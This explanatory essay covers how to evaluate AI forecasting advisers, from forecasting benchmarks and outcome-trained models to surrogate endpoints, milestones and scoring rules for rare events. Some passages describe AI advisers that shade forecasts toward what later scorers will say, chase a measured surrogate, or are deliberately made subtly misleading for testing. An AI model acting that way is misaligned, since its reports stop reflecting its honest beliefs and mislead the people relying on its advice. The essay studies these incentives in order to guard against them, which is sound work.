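In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best, from the start-up Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. That is weaker support for parity, because a slightly less accurate system could easily produce the same result. The institute interprets the results as parity, not as a lead for AI.

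Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute thinks market questions test judgment better, because they often concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out how often things happen. In a preliminary ranking, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions.

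### The professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus has run a separate contest since 2024, now called FutureEval, in which AI systems ("bots") compete with current human professionals on new questions. The spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. They had three days per question, while the bots had an hour and a half. The professionals could also read each other's forecasts and comments, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

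Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions could not help a bot onto the team. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it, so a negative score means the professionals did better.

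| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the second quarter of 2025, the gap in accuracy between professional forecasters and bots was about as large as if the professionals had given the actual outcome a 73% chance whenever the bots gave it 60%. By spring 2026, the gap had shrunk to the equivalent of 60.8% versus 60%. Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

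That advantage was smaller by the summer. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten. The contest had grown to 274 bots, and a team of all of them scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. Combining answers from many AI systems seems to help only if most of the systems are good.

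Open competition has produced similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup in late August. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not match the best human forecasters.

### Old baselines and market prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the company's objection to the 2024 baseline and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone. They normally discuss questions and update their answers, and research has found that teams of superforecasters outperform individuals.

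The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The old round favours the humans in one respect. As a reader of an earlier update by Bastani and colleagues pointed out, it compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The objection hardly applies to FutureEval, where the humans are current and can talk to each other. Good Judgment cited Metaculus in July because its professionals had always led "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results no longer support that case.

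Good Judgment also objects to the questions. One of them, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, counts as a market question even though a sports database settles it, and few clients need the answer. The company gets its own questions from people with decisions to make. This objection matters more to a hospital group, because a new round of superforecasters would not resolve it.

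The other dispute concerns the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with its questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, which suggests that it mostly repeated them. Dominus also looked for entries that beat the market price and found none after correcting for running 527 tests at once. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Both pass an ordinary significance test without the correction, and there is some reason to leave it out for them, since other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests.

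So the superforecasters fail the strict test too. They also saw the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Beating a market price is hard for anyone, and an AI system that matches it may have reached the same figure from the same evidence. The models' results without a price should worry a client more. ForecastBench runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with the price and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%. These models could not search the web, so the 51.5 understates what a full forecasting system can do. Still, the hospital group will have no market price for its patients' strokes.

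Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system relied on market prices. The newspaper backtested the system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024. The system did as well as the market, and its written reasons cited market trackers as a main source. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters were certain of the September 2025 rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s percent. The superforecasters' Brier score on that question was therefore only about 0.006 better than the market's.

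### Training on questions that have resolved

Past questions can also be used to train a model, as they were in the comparison of scoring rules. The developer has to limit the model to material from before each question's date, but nobody has to grade its reasoning, because rewards are based on the outcomes.

Lightning Rod, a start-up, calls its version Future-as-Label, because the later event supplies the "label", or correct answer. Its trained model, Foresight-32B, scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions it had not seen, while Qwen3-235B, a general model about seven times its size, scored 0.211. Foresight-32B also ranked first in the sports section of Prophet Arena, a live contest, so leakage cannot explain that result. Mantic, a forecasting company, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B similar training and raised its backtest score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 is an uninformative forecast and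 100 a perfect one. This brought it level with Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* covers questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who will become the next head of a company. The model has to name an answer and state how confident it is. Two of Paleka's co-authors, Shashwat Goel and Jonas Geiping, worked on the project. To guard against leakage, the project took both the questions and the background material from a stored archive of news. The resulting model, OpenForecaster, has only 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025. Training also improved its calibration on tests unrelated to forecasting, which matters to someone who wants advice more than forecasts.

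This kind of training can also leak answers. If a model is trained on "Who will win the election?" before "Who will win the primaries?", it can answer the second question from memory, and the reward encourages it to memorise. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but by the time the model reaches each event, it has learned about almost everything that came before, so it practises predicting only a short way ahead.

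### From public events to the hospital's choice

If its adviser does well in such tests, the hospital group has more reason to listen to it than to a system that argues well but has no forecasting record. A system that forecasts company results and elections about as well as professionals do can evidently find relevant evidence, work out how often similar things happen, and turn this into sensible probabilities. Forecasting strokes requires all of these abilities.

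But unlike ordinary test questions, the 60% and the 5% each depend on a choice the group has not made yet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Newer systems have probably improved. The specialists Alexander spoke to expected gradual progress and thought AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was preparing to measure this properly.

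Forecasters who are skilled in one subject may also do poorly in another. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitics, but they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI solved one before the year ended. Good average results over a large sample can hide such failures. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some highly consequential areas. Tests on events a few months away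 also don't show whether the skill lasts for five years, or whether it holds when patients' lives depend on the answer.

The group can close part of the gap by asking the adviser to forecast next quarter's strokes, falls and missed prescriptions at each of its clinics, then comparing the forecasts' accuracy with that of a simple projection of last year's figures. The results will be known soon and involve the group's own patients, although outcomes at the same clinic in the same quarter will be partly correlated.

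The group also has years of unpublished records, which most builders of backtests lack. The adviser can't have seen them in training or find them on the web. The group would still have to pick the questions by a fixed rule, such as every clinic in every quarter, because staff who chose from memory would pick the quarters when something went wrong. The adviser might still benefit from general knowledge of later events, such as a drug shortage. With those precautions, the group could have several hundred scored forecasts within a week, though none would be about programme B, which its clinics have never used.

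## Advice whose results take years to arrive

Forecasts about next quarter can show the hospital group how well its adviser predicts in general, but not whether programme A was the right choice. The stroke register won't show that until 2032, by which time patients will have had five years of the programme, so the group needs something it can measure sooner.

Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because deaths and strokes take years to accumulate and patients want new treatments now. They often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for the late outcome that matters, such as tumour size for survival or blood pressure for strokes. This can save a lot of time. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a group of breast-cancer trials in which a fifth of the patients had relapsed or died after about six years, but it took about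 13 years for a fifth to die.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice set the standard for surrogates in 1989. He wanted a surrogate to "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint", as Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote him. His main criterion is that, for anyone who knows a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, this means

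P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

If blood pressure met Prentice's criterion for strokes, two similar patients with the same reading would have the same stroke risk, even if one reached it with a drug and the other with a diet. The surrogate, here blood pressure, must also predict the outcome. Prentice stated the criterion in terms of the rate at which patients suffer the outcome.

All of the treatment's effect on the outcome therefore has to pass through the surrogate. A drug that lowers blood pressure but also makes blood clot more easily would not meet this criterion. Checking the criterion takes a trial that follows patients until the late outcome, and the surrogate was supposed to avoid that wait. Even if the trial finds no remaining effect of the treatment, there could still be one. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement a very high and probably unrealistic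 standard. Clients can still usefully ask, about any early result, whether the advice could affect the outcome in a way that the measurement misses.

### The heart-rhythm drugs

People who survive a heart attack and then have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

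According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave each of 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs to see whether any of them suppressed the extra beats. At least one drug did so in 1,727 patients, and only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Treatment had therefore already succeeded, by the surrogate measure, in every patient in the comparison.

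After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, reported in Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients had died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers could not explain why more patients died on the drugs.

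An adviser who predicted that the drugs would suppress extra heartbeats would have earned an excellent score, but a doctor who followed that adviser would have killed patients.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made a different mistake with the same trial, applying its warning to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence. CAST had enrolled a narrow, high-risk group, and the 1989 report had said that nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients.

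### How a surrogate and an outcome come apart

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the *surrogate paradox* as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 heart patients, 500 have badly scarred hearts. Scars cause both extra beats and deaths, so 50 of these patients die within a year, compared with 10 of the other 500, who have few extra beats. A drug then removes the extra beats from everyone. Someone who relied on extra beats as the surrogate would expect all 1,000 patients to die at the 2% rate of those who had few, which is 20 deaths. But the scars are still there, so 60 patients would still die. If the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in 4% of patients, the total is about 100.

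Another cause, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important, is that doctors react to the surrogate. If a breast tumour hasn't vanished after the first round of drugs, the doctor may follow surgery with more aggressive treatment. A worse first drug can then lead to the same survival as a better one, because more of its patients get the stronger follow-up.

The same article reports a case where a surrogate was a good guide to which patients would do well but nearly useless for choosing a treatment. Across 12 trials with 11,955 breast-cancer patients, those whose tumours vanished before surgery had less than half the rate of relapse and similar events seen in other patients. But treatments that made more tumours vanish did not reliably reduce relapses. Differences between treatments in how often tumours vanished accounted for only 3% of the variation in their effects on relapse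 and similar events.

The hospital group is choosing a treatment, so it needs evidence from many trials that each measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Such evidence can go out of date. In ten trials of treatments for advanced bowel cancer, effects on the time until the disease progressed accounted for 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later set of 22 trials, after more follow-up treatments had become available, they accounted for 46%.

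### Combining several early measurements

One measurement will rarely catch every route from a treatment to an outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that records who received the treatment and what happened to them early on. The other follows different people for long enough to record the late outcome, and need not show who was treated. The researchers use the second set to learn how early measurements S and personal characteristics X predict the late outcome Y:

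μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here E stands for an average, and μ is the *surrogate index*, the late outcome that one would expect for a person with those early results. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If chance decided who was treated, the estimated effect is

E[μ(S, X) | treated] − E[μ(S, X) | untreated].

Suppose a school system tests smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation. The simplest way to estimate it is to multiply the gain in mathematics scores by the weight mathematics has in predicting graduation, do the same for reading, and add the two results.

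The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. First, no unrecorded factor influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome, which random assignment guarantees. Second, the early measurements together meet Prentice's criterion. Third, the link between early and late results is the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. They prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the data the method uses. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version for cases where an unrecorded factor influences both the early and the late results.

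Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme from the 1980s whose long-run results they already knew. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to estimate this effect from the early data without using the long-run result, building the index from records of 13,725 people in three other places.

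| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Full nine years | 6.4 | |

The programme's effect faded, so anyone who projected the early gains forward would have expected nearly twice the true benefit. After a year and a half, the index's estimate was almost exactly right.

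The close match is impressive, but the test was easier than it looks. The first six quarters are part of the nine-year average and contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points. The researchers could also see afterwards that six quarters were enough, but someone using the method at the time might have stopped at three and underestimated the effect by a third. The six-quarter version failed when the researchers used the hidden data to check comparability, so the match may be partly luck. Without Prentice's criterion, the same data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

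In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise on nine long-running trials in poor countries. The index was usually too low, by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the trials had not measured all the ways the programmes worked. They suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the benefit. That seems safe only if the unmeasured routes lead to benefits, unlike in CAST, where the unmeasured route led to deaths.

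### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Online companies are good places to test surrogates because they run thousands of experiments and can extend some of them. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines 1,098 variations on Netflix's personalisation algorithms, each of which the company had tried on a random group of members. It compares conclusions drawn from an index built from the first 14 days of an outcome with the results after 63 days.

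The index and the full data gave the same verdict (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95% of the time. But about 79% of variations made no significant difference at 63 days, so always predicting "no difference" would have matched the full data 79% of the time. The 95% may also be slightly too high. The index showed a significant effect for 13.5% of variations and the full data for 21%, so they could have agreed on at most 92.5%.

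The results for launches are more useful. Of the variations the company would have launched based on the index, 79% also merited a launch on the 63-day results. The index identified 65% of all the variations that merited a launch, and it never favoured one that turned out to be significantly harmful. Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests, which is possible because each test would last two weeks instead of two months. The hospital group can't run many more blood-pressure programmes to make up for a missed improvement.

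Sixty-three days is also not very long, and that total includes the first 14. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts, from 15 online platforms and four universities, on longer periods. Most thought that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. The exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, such as pricing and content quality. For example, Facebook once switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

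The experts' confidence rests on uneven evidence, because companies usually stop experiments that look very bad early on and so have fewer long-run results for harmful changes. One participant also warned that a surrogate can stop working once people try to improve it. Suppose a company finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts notifying everybody every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts much about day 60. An adviser rewarded for six-month readings would have a similar reason to recommend whatever improves the reading. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for at least a few well-run long experiments to check the short ones against.

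### Milestones for advice without precedent

A surrogate needs past cases that show how early results relate to late ones. Much important advice, such as how a government should respond to a new technology, has no such cases. The adviser then has to state the links itself by naming *milestones*, intermediate events that should occur if the advice is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees, which produced the 75 questions about AI risk, are a systematic way to do this. A forecaster starts with a late event, picks an early event that bears on it, and gives two probabilities for the late event, one if the early event happens and one if it doesn't. Each outcome of the early event becomes a branch, where the forecaster can pick the next early event. The two probabilities, weighted by how likely each branch is, must average to the forecaster's original probability for the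 late event.

The institute rated its questions by their value of information. If p is the probability of a milestone, and a and b are the probabilities of the late event with and without it, one way to calculate this value is

p(1 − p)(a − b)².

This is the amount by which learning about the milestone should improve the forecaster's expected Brier score, if the three probabilities are right. Three milestones for programme A might look like this:

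| Milestone | Probability | "Fewer than 320 strokes" if it happens | If it doesn't | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average blood pressure lower after six months | 96% | 61% | 30% | 0.004 |
| At least 85% of patients still collecting their drugs after a year | 50% | 75% | 45% | 0.023 |
| Fewer than 64 strokes in the first year | 53% | 74% | 45% | 0.021 |

It would matter a lot if blood pressure failed to fall, but the adviser is nearly certain that it will fall. The last row assumes a steady average of 63 strokes a year. The first-year count is informative because those strokes are part of the five-year total, but it is weak evidence of whether the adviser understands the programme. A count of 63 in the register is only 1.4 times as likely for an adviser who expects 315 strokes in five years as for a rival who expects 350.

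The group can score the middle columns of such a table only in 2032. Until then, it can learn whether patients kept collecting their drugs but not whether this prevents strokes, so an adviser could predict every milestone well and still be wrong about the outcome. In CAST, too, the drugs reliably suppressed the extra beats but did not reduce deaths. The group can check earlier whether the adviser updates its forecast consistently. If 85% of patients are still collecting their drugs after a year, the adviser should raise its forecast to about 75%, unless other news has come in. If it leaves the forecast at 60%, the forecast is inconsistent with the links it gave.

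### Scoring against later forecasts

Another way to get an early score is to compare a forecast with a later one on the same question, by the same forecaster or by others. The later forecast should be better informed, even if the event is still years away.

*AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post by someone who builds forecasting bots, recommends that developers on a small budget score each bot against the combined forecast of a crowd. The bot gets feedback at once, and the post estimates that a perfect match would place a bot among the top 5% of individual forecasters. But a bot could also match the crowd by copying it, and no bot can beat the crowd by this measure.

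Scoring against what others will say later removes the option of copying, though not every bad incentive. If a forecaster reports q and the later forecast is r, the expected squared gap is

(q − E[r])² + Var(r).

The forecaster can only influence the first term, so it scores best by reporting what it expects the others to say. This matches its honest belief only if it expects them to be right on average. Suppose the hospital's adviser believes 60%, but expects a panel of cardiologists to be too optimistic next year and say 70%. It then scores best by saying 70% now. If the later forecast comes from a newer model by the same company, both models may share the same mistakes, and the adviser gets credit for them. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, a post by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, adds that such chained forecasts bring layers of indirection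 and more work.

Scoring a forecaster against its own later forecasts is worse, because it rewards refusing to update. Suppose the register lists 90 strokes in the first year instead of the expected 63. Even if strokes occur at the expected rate for the next four years, the chance of fewer than 320 in total is now only about 8%. An adviser that honestly cuts its forecast from 60% to 8% receives a penalty of 0.27, whereas one that repeats 60% receives none.

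A forecaster's revisions are useful even if nobody turns them into a reward. A good forecast already includes everything the forecaster knows, so nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. News will raise or lower individual forecasts, but over many unrelated questions the changes should average out to about zero. If an adviser gave a set of events a 60% chance and a year later gives them 50% on average, either the early forecasts were too high or the later ones are too low. People checking the advice can notice this years before the events resolve.

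Some questions also produce partial results before the final answer is known. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a bot that predicts, on 1 September, 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If 10,000 occur in September alone, the forecast is almost certainly too low. Checking partial results works best for running totals such as flu cases or strokes, and each question needs its own definition of a partial result.

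### From one-year questions to five-year ones

All these methods are ways to get early evidence about one particular piece of advice. One plan for AI forecasters is instead to find forecasting methods that work and apply them to questions that take too long to resolve. Developers would train AI systems on short-range questions, where answers arrive quickly, and let medium-range forecasts draw on the short-range ones. Beyond about a year there are too few outcomes to learn from, so people would have to judge the quality of the AI's reasoning themselves. They would learn how to do this by experimenting on medium-range questions.

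Researchers would test, for example, whether arguments from analogy lead to accurate forecasts, or whether people do better when two AI systems argue opposite sides. They would look for lessons that a person can understand and apply elsewhere, such as "analogies usually mislead", rather than a 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody knows. In other experiments, a team would make the AI systems as subtly misleading as possible and see whether people who relied on their advice noticed. If people fall for bad one-year forecasts, they have no reason to trust their judgement of five-year ones.

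The plan depends on an assumption much like comparability, that what makes a one-year forecast good also makes a five-year forecast good. This is open to doubt. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that people who forecast a few months ahead learn that things usually change more slowly than one expects, which helps them at that range but may mislead them over ten years. Short records also favour forecasters who ignore rare shocks. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that a given decade will pass without one, and a forecaster who always said 0% will then have a better record than one who correctly said 2%.

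Groups with good short-range records have also disagreed about the long run. According to the same post, Samotsvety was fairly confident that AI would transform the world, while the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its study of existential risk were more doubtful. The two groups can't both be well calibrated on that question, and short-range skill alone doesn't show which to believe.

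There is little direct evidence about long-range accuracy. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock wrote that nothing showed that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. His later study of slow-moving variables, *Hurdles*, is more encouraging. It reports that experts' forecasts 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. That score alone doesn't establish skill, because if only 8% of the events happened, someone who gave each event an 8% chance would score about the same. *Hurdles* also found that specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, which is better evidence of skill because a low base rate would have helped both groups equally.

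Researchers could test part of the assumption within a year by ranking twenty forecasting methods on one-month questions and checking whether the ranking holds on twelve-month questions. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect the twelve-month ranking to hold at five years. If it does, the plan has some support, though five years leaves much more time for surprises.

### Blood pressure after six months

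Blood pressure is a tempting surrogate for strokes because the hospital group can measure it in every patient. In six months, the 10,000 patients will have only about 32 strokes, and chance will typically move that number up or down by about 6. The average of 10,000 blood-pressure readings, however, is accurate to a fraction of a millimetre of mercury (mmHg).

Blood pressure is also one of the best-supported surrogates in medicine. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, compared blood pressure and strokes across 18 trials of drugs against placebo or no treatment. Differences in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) accounted for 41% of the variation in stroke reduction between trials. They calculated that a new treatment must lower blood pressure by 7.1 mmHg relative to the control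 group before one can predict with reasonable confidence that it will prevent any strokes. They could not find such a threshold for deaths.

If programme A lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg more than no treatment would, the group can expect it to prevent some strokes. But the group is choosing between A and B, two active programmes that may differ by only 2 or 3 mmHg, far below the threshold for expecting a difference in strokes. The trials also averaged readings from the first year onwards, so they don't show how well a single reading at six months would predict the effect on strokes.

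A more basic problem is that the adviser forecasts the same fall in blood pressure from both programmes but about 35 fewer strokes under A. If those forecasts are right, blood pressure at six months doesn't capture A's advantage, and Prentice's criterion fails for this choice. The group should ask the adviser why it forecasts fewer strokes under A. One possible reason is that patients tend to stay on A, so the programmes look alike at six months but differ later as people on B stop taking their drugs.

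The group could then add a second early measurement and build a small surrogate index. Suppose it tries both programmes for six months on some of its patients, assigned at random. Blood pressure is the same under both, but 85% of the patients on A are still taking their drugs, compared with 75% on B. In the group's old records, among patients with similar blood pressure, 2.9% of those still taking their drugs at six months had a stroke within five years, compared with 4.9% of the others. Multiplying the ten-point gap between the programmes by the two-point gap in risk gives 0.2 percentage points, or 20 fewer strokes among 10,000 patients under A.

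That supports the direction of the adviser's prediction but not the full 35. Even the 20 may be too high, because people who take their pills reliably probably also smoke less and exercise more, which would make the drugs look more effective in the old records than they are. The 20 may also be too low, if more patients stop taking B after the six months. Neither measurement covers falls, so they need to be counted separately.

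Blood pressure is still useful as a warning. If the average hasn't fallen after six months, the adviser's forecast for A drops from 60% to 30%. That is still well above its 5% forecast for B, so the group would do better to look for missed prescriptions and doses that are too low than to switch programmes. If the average has fallen, as almost everyone expects, the forecast for A rises to 61%.

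## Rare events and questions no event will answer

Some forecasts behind a recommendation concern events that almost certainly won't happen but would matter a great deal if they did. Suppose programme A depends on one drug, and the hospital group asks how likely the regulator is to withdraw it in any given year. The adviser says 0.1% and the rival says 1%. A withdrawal would force 10,000 patients onto another treatment within weeks. Even if the rival is right, there is a 95% chance that five years pass without a withdrawal, in which case the group will have learned almost nothing about whom to believe.

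Waiting longer can make matters worse. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. In each quiet year, a forecaster who says 2% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0004, and one who says 0% gets none. When the catastrophe comes, the penalties are 0.96 and 1, a difference that makes up for 99 quiet years, so the better forecaster usually takes the lead in the end. But the catastrophe takes 50 years to arrive on average, and there is a 55% chance that the first 30 years pass without one. In that case, a government choosing between the two forecasters on their 30-year record would hire the one who said 0%.

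### What a quiet record can show

If an event has a 1% chance of happening in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 298 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99). The group therefore needs about 300 trials without the event to reject the rival's figure of 1% at the usual 5% level. With one drug and one trial a year, that would take 300 years. Rejecting a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials. Seeing no event in 300 trials would not confirm the adviser's figure of 0.1%, because a true rate of 0.5% would produce that result 22% of the time.

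Scoring the forecasts doesn't solve this problem. If the true rate is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% has an expected score of 0.00998. The table shows the chance that the worse forecaster gets the better total score.

| Independent questions | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 1% |

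People usually recommend the logarithmic rule for rare events because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. It helps with 1,000 questions, but with 300 or fewer it makes no difference here, because there are too few events for any rule to work with. Wrong rulings on whether an event happened also do more harm when events are rare. If one ruling in 100 is wrong, events that happen 0.1% of the time will appear to happen about 1.1% of the time.

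The group can get more trials by pooling drugs. Suppose each adviser gives a probability of withdrawal for each of the 1,000 drugs on the market. If 1% is typical, the group should see about ten withdrawals next year, and if 0.1% is typical, about one. A single year would probably show which adviser is better at judging drugs in general. It would show less about programme A's drug, which may be unusual. The withdrawals may also be correlated, like the answers to the mpox questions, if many drugs share an ingredient.

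Pooling also requires a group of similar events, and the most worrying risks may not belong to one. An adviser can predict drug withdrawals well by studying decades of records and still have no idea how likely a new kind of disaster is. Sempere suspects that forecasters may not be considering what will actually happen with AI. He points out that most observers, including people who had worried about AI for years, failed to foresee the rise of language models.

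The adviser can also forecast the steps that lead to the event. It might say that the regulator opens a formal safety review of 2% of drugs each year and withdraws 5% of the drugs it reviews, which together give a 0.1% chance of withdrawal per drug each year. With 1,000 drugs, the group can check the 2% within a year, since there should be about 20 reviews. Checking the 5% takes longer, perhaps a decade. The calculation assumes that every withdrawal starts with a review, so it leaves out overnight withdrawals after a factory fire or a sudden cluster of deaths.

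Near misses are harder to interpret. If the regulator opens 30 reviews in a year and withdraws nothing, one adviser may take this as a sign of growing danger and another as proof that reviews catch problems early. The group should make both of them say beforehand what they would conclude from such a year.

### When there is nothing to wait for

For other questions, waiting would not help. If an adviser gives a 3% chance of human extinction by 2100 and extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Good outcomes can also distort a forecaster's incentives. Sempere notes that a forecaster paid in money to predict whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth does best to say "no", because the prize would be worth little if the answer were "yes".

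In conceptual research and ethics, no event will show whether a definition of fairness is a good one, or whether a stroke is twice as bad as a fall that puts someone in hospital. People who want to score answers to such questions have instead checked them against other people's forecasts, the conclusion people would reach after long thought, or the rules of probability.

### Forecasting the other forecasters

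Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, take forecasters with strong track records on ordinary questions and split them into two teams that have no contact with each other. Everyone makes a forecast on a question that no event will settle, and each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and accurate does best by working out the most accurate answer.

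An example from the same paper shows how this can go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and they win only if all three give the same number. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, nobody gains by switching alone, so the lazy answer is as stable as the careful one. This changes if Anna always does the serious work and the others know that somebody does. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing it too, which is in their interest as long as the prize is worth the effort and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

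That last condition is plausible for pandemic deaths but much less so for ethics. Two careful philosophers may well expect each other to reach different conclusions, and each would then best predict the other's conclusion by guessing about the other's upbringing.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from their honest beliefs:

- They may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias, like an adviser that shades its stroke forecast towards what it expects optimistic cardiologists to say. The remedy is to recruit only people with good records, so that nobody expects a bias.
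- They may hold information that the other team lacks, and ignore it. The remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
- They may be lazy. Organisers can require visible contributions to the team's discussion and let outside judges reward the best written reasons.
- They may cheat by agreeing on a number with a friend on the other team. Organisers can hide who is on which team, or use more than two teams.

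The 0.5% is less reassuring than it looks because it is only the chance that nobody on the other team finds the article. The prize depends on that team's median, which moves only if whoever finds the article persuades the rest. The calculation also assumes that people search independently.

To test whether the method reduces accuracy, the researchers used questions that did have answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised a random third of them prizes for the best Brier scores, another third prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the rest a lottery in which accuracy played no part. They scaled the errors so that the lottery group's average was 0 and lower was better. The median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for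 the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the figures were −0.61, −0.51 and −0.32, so the panel group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

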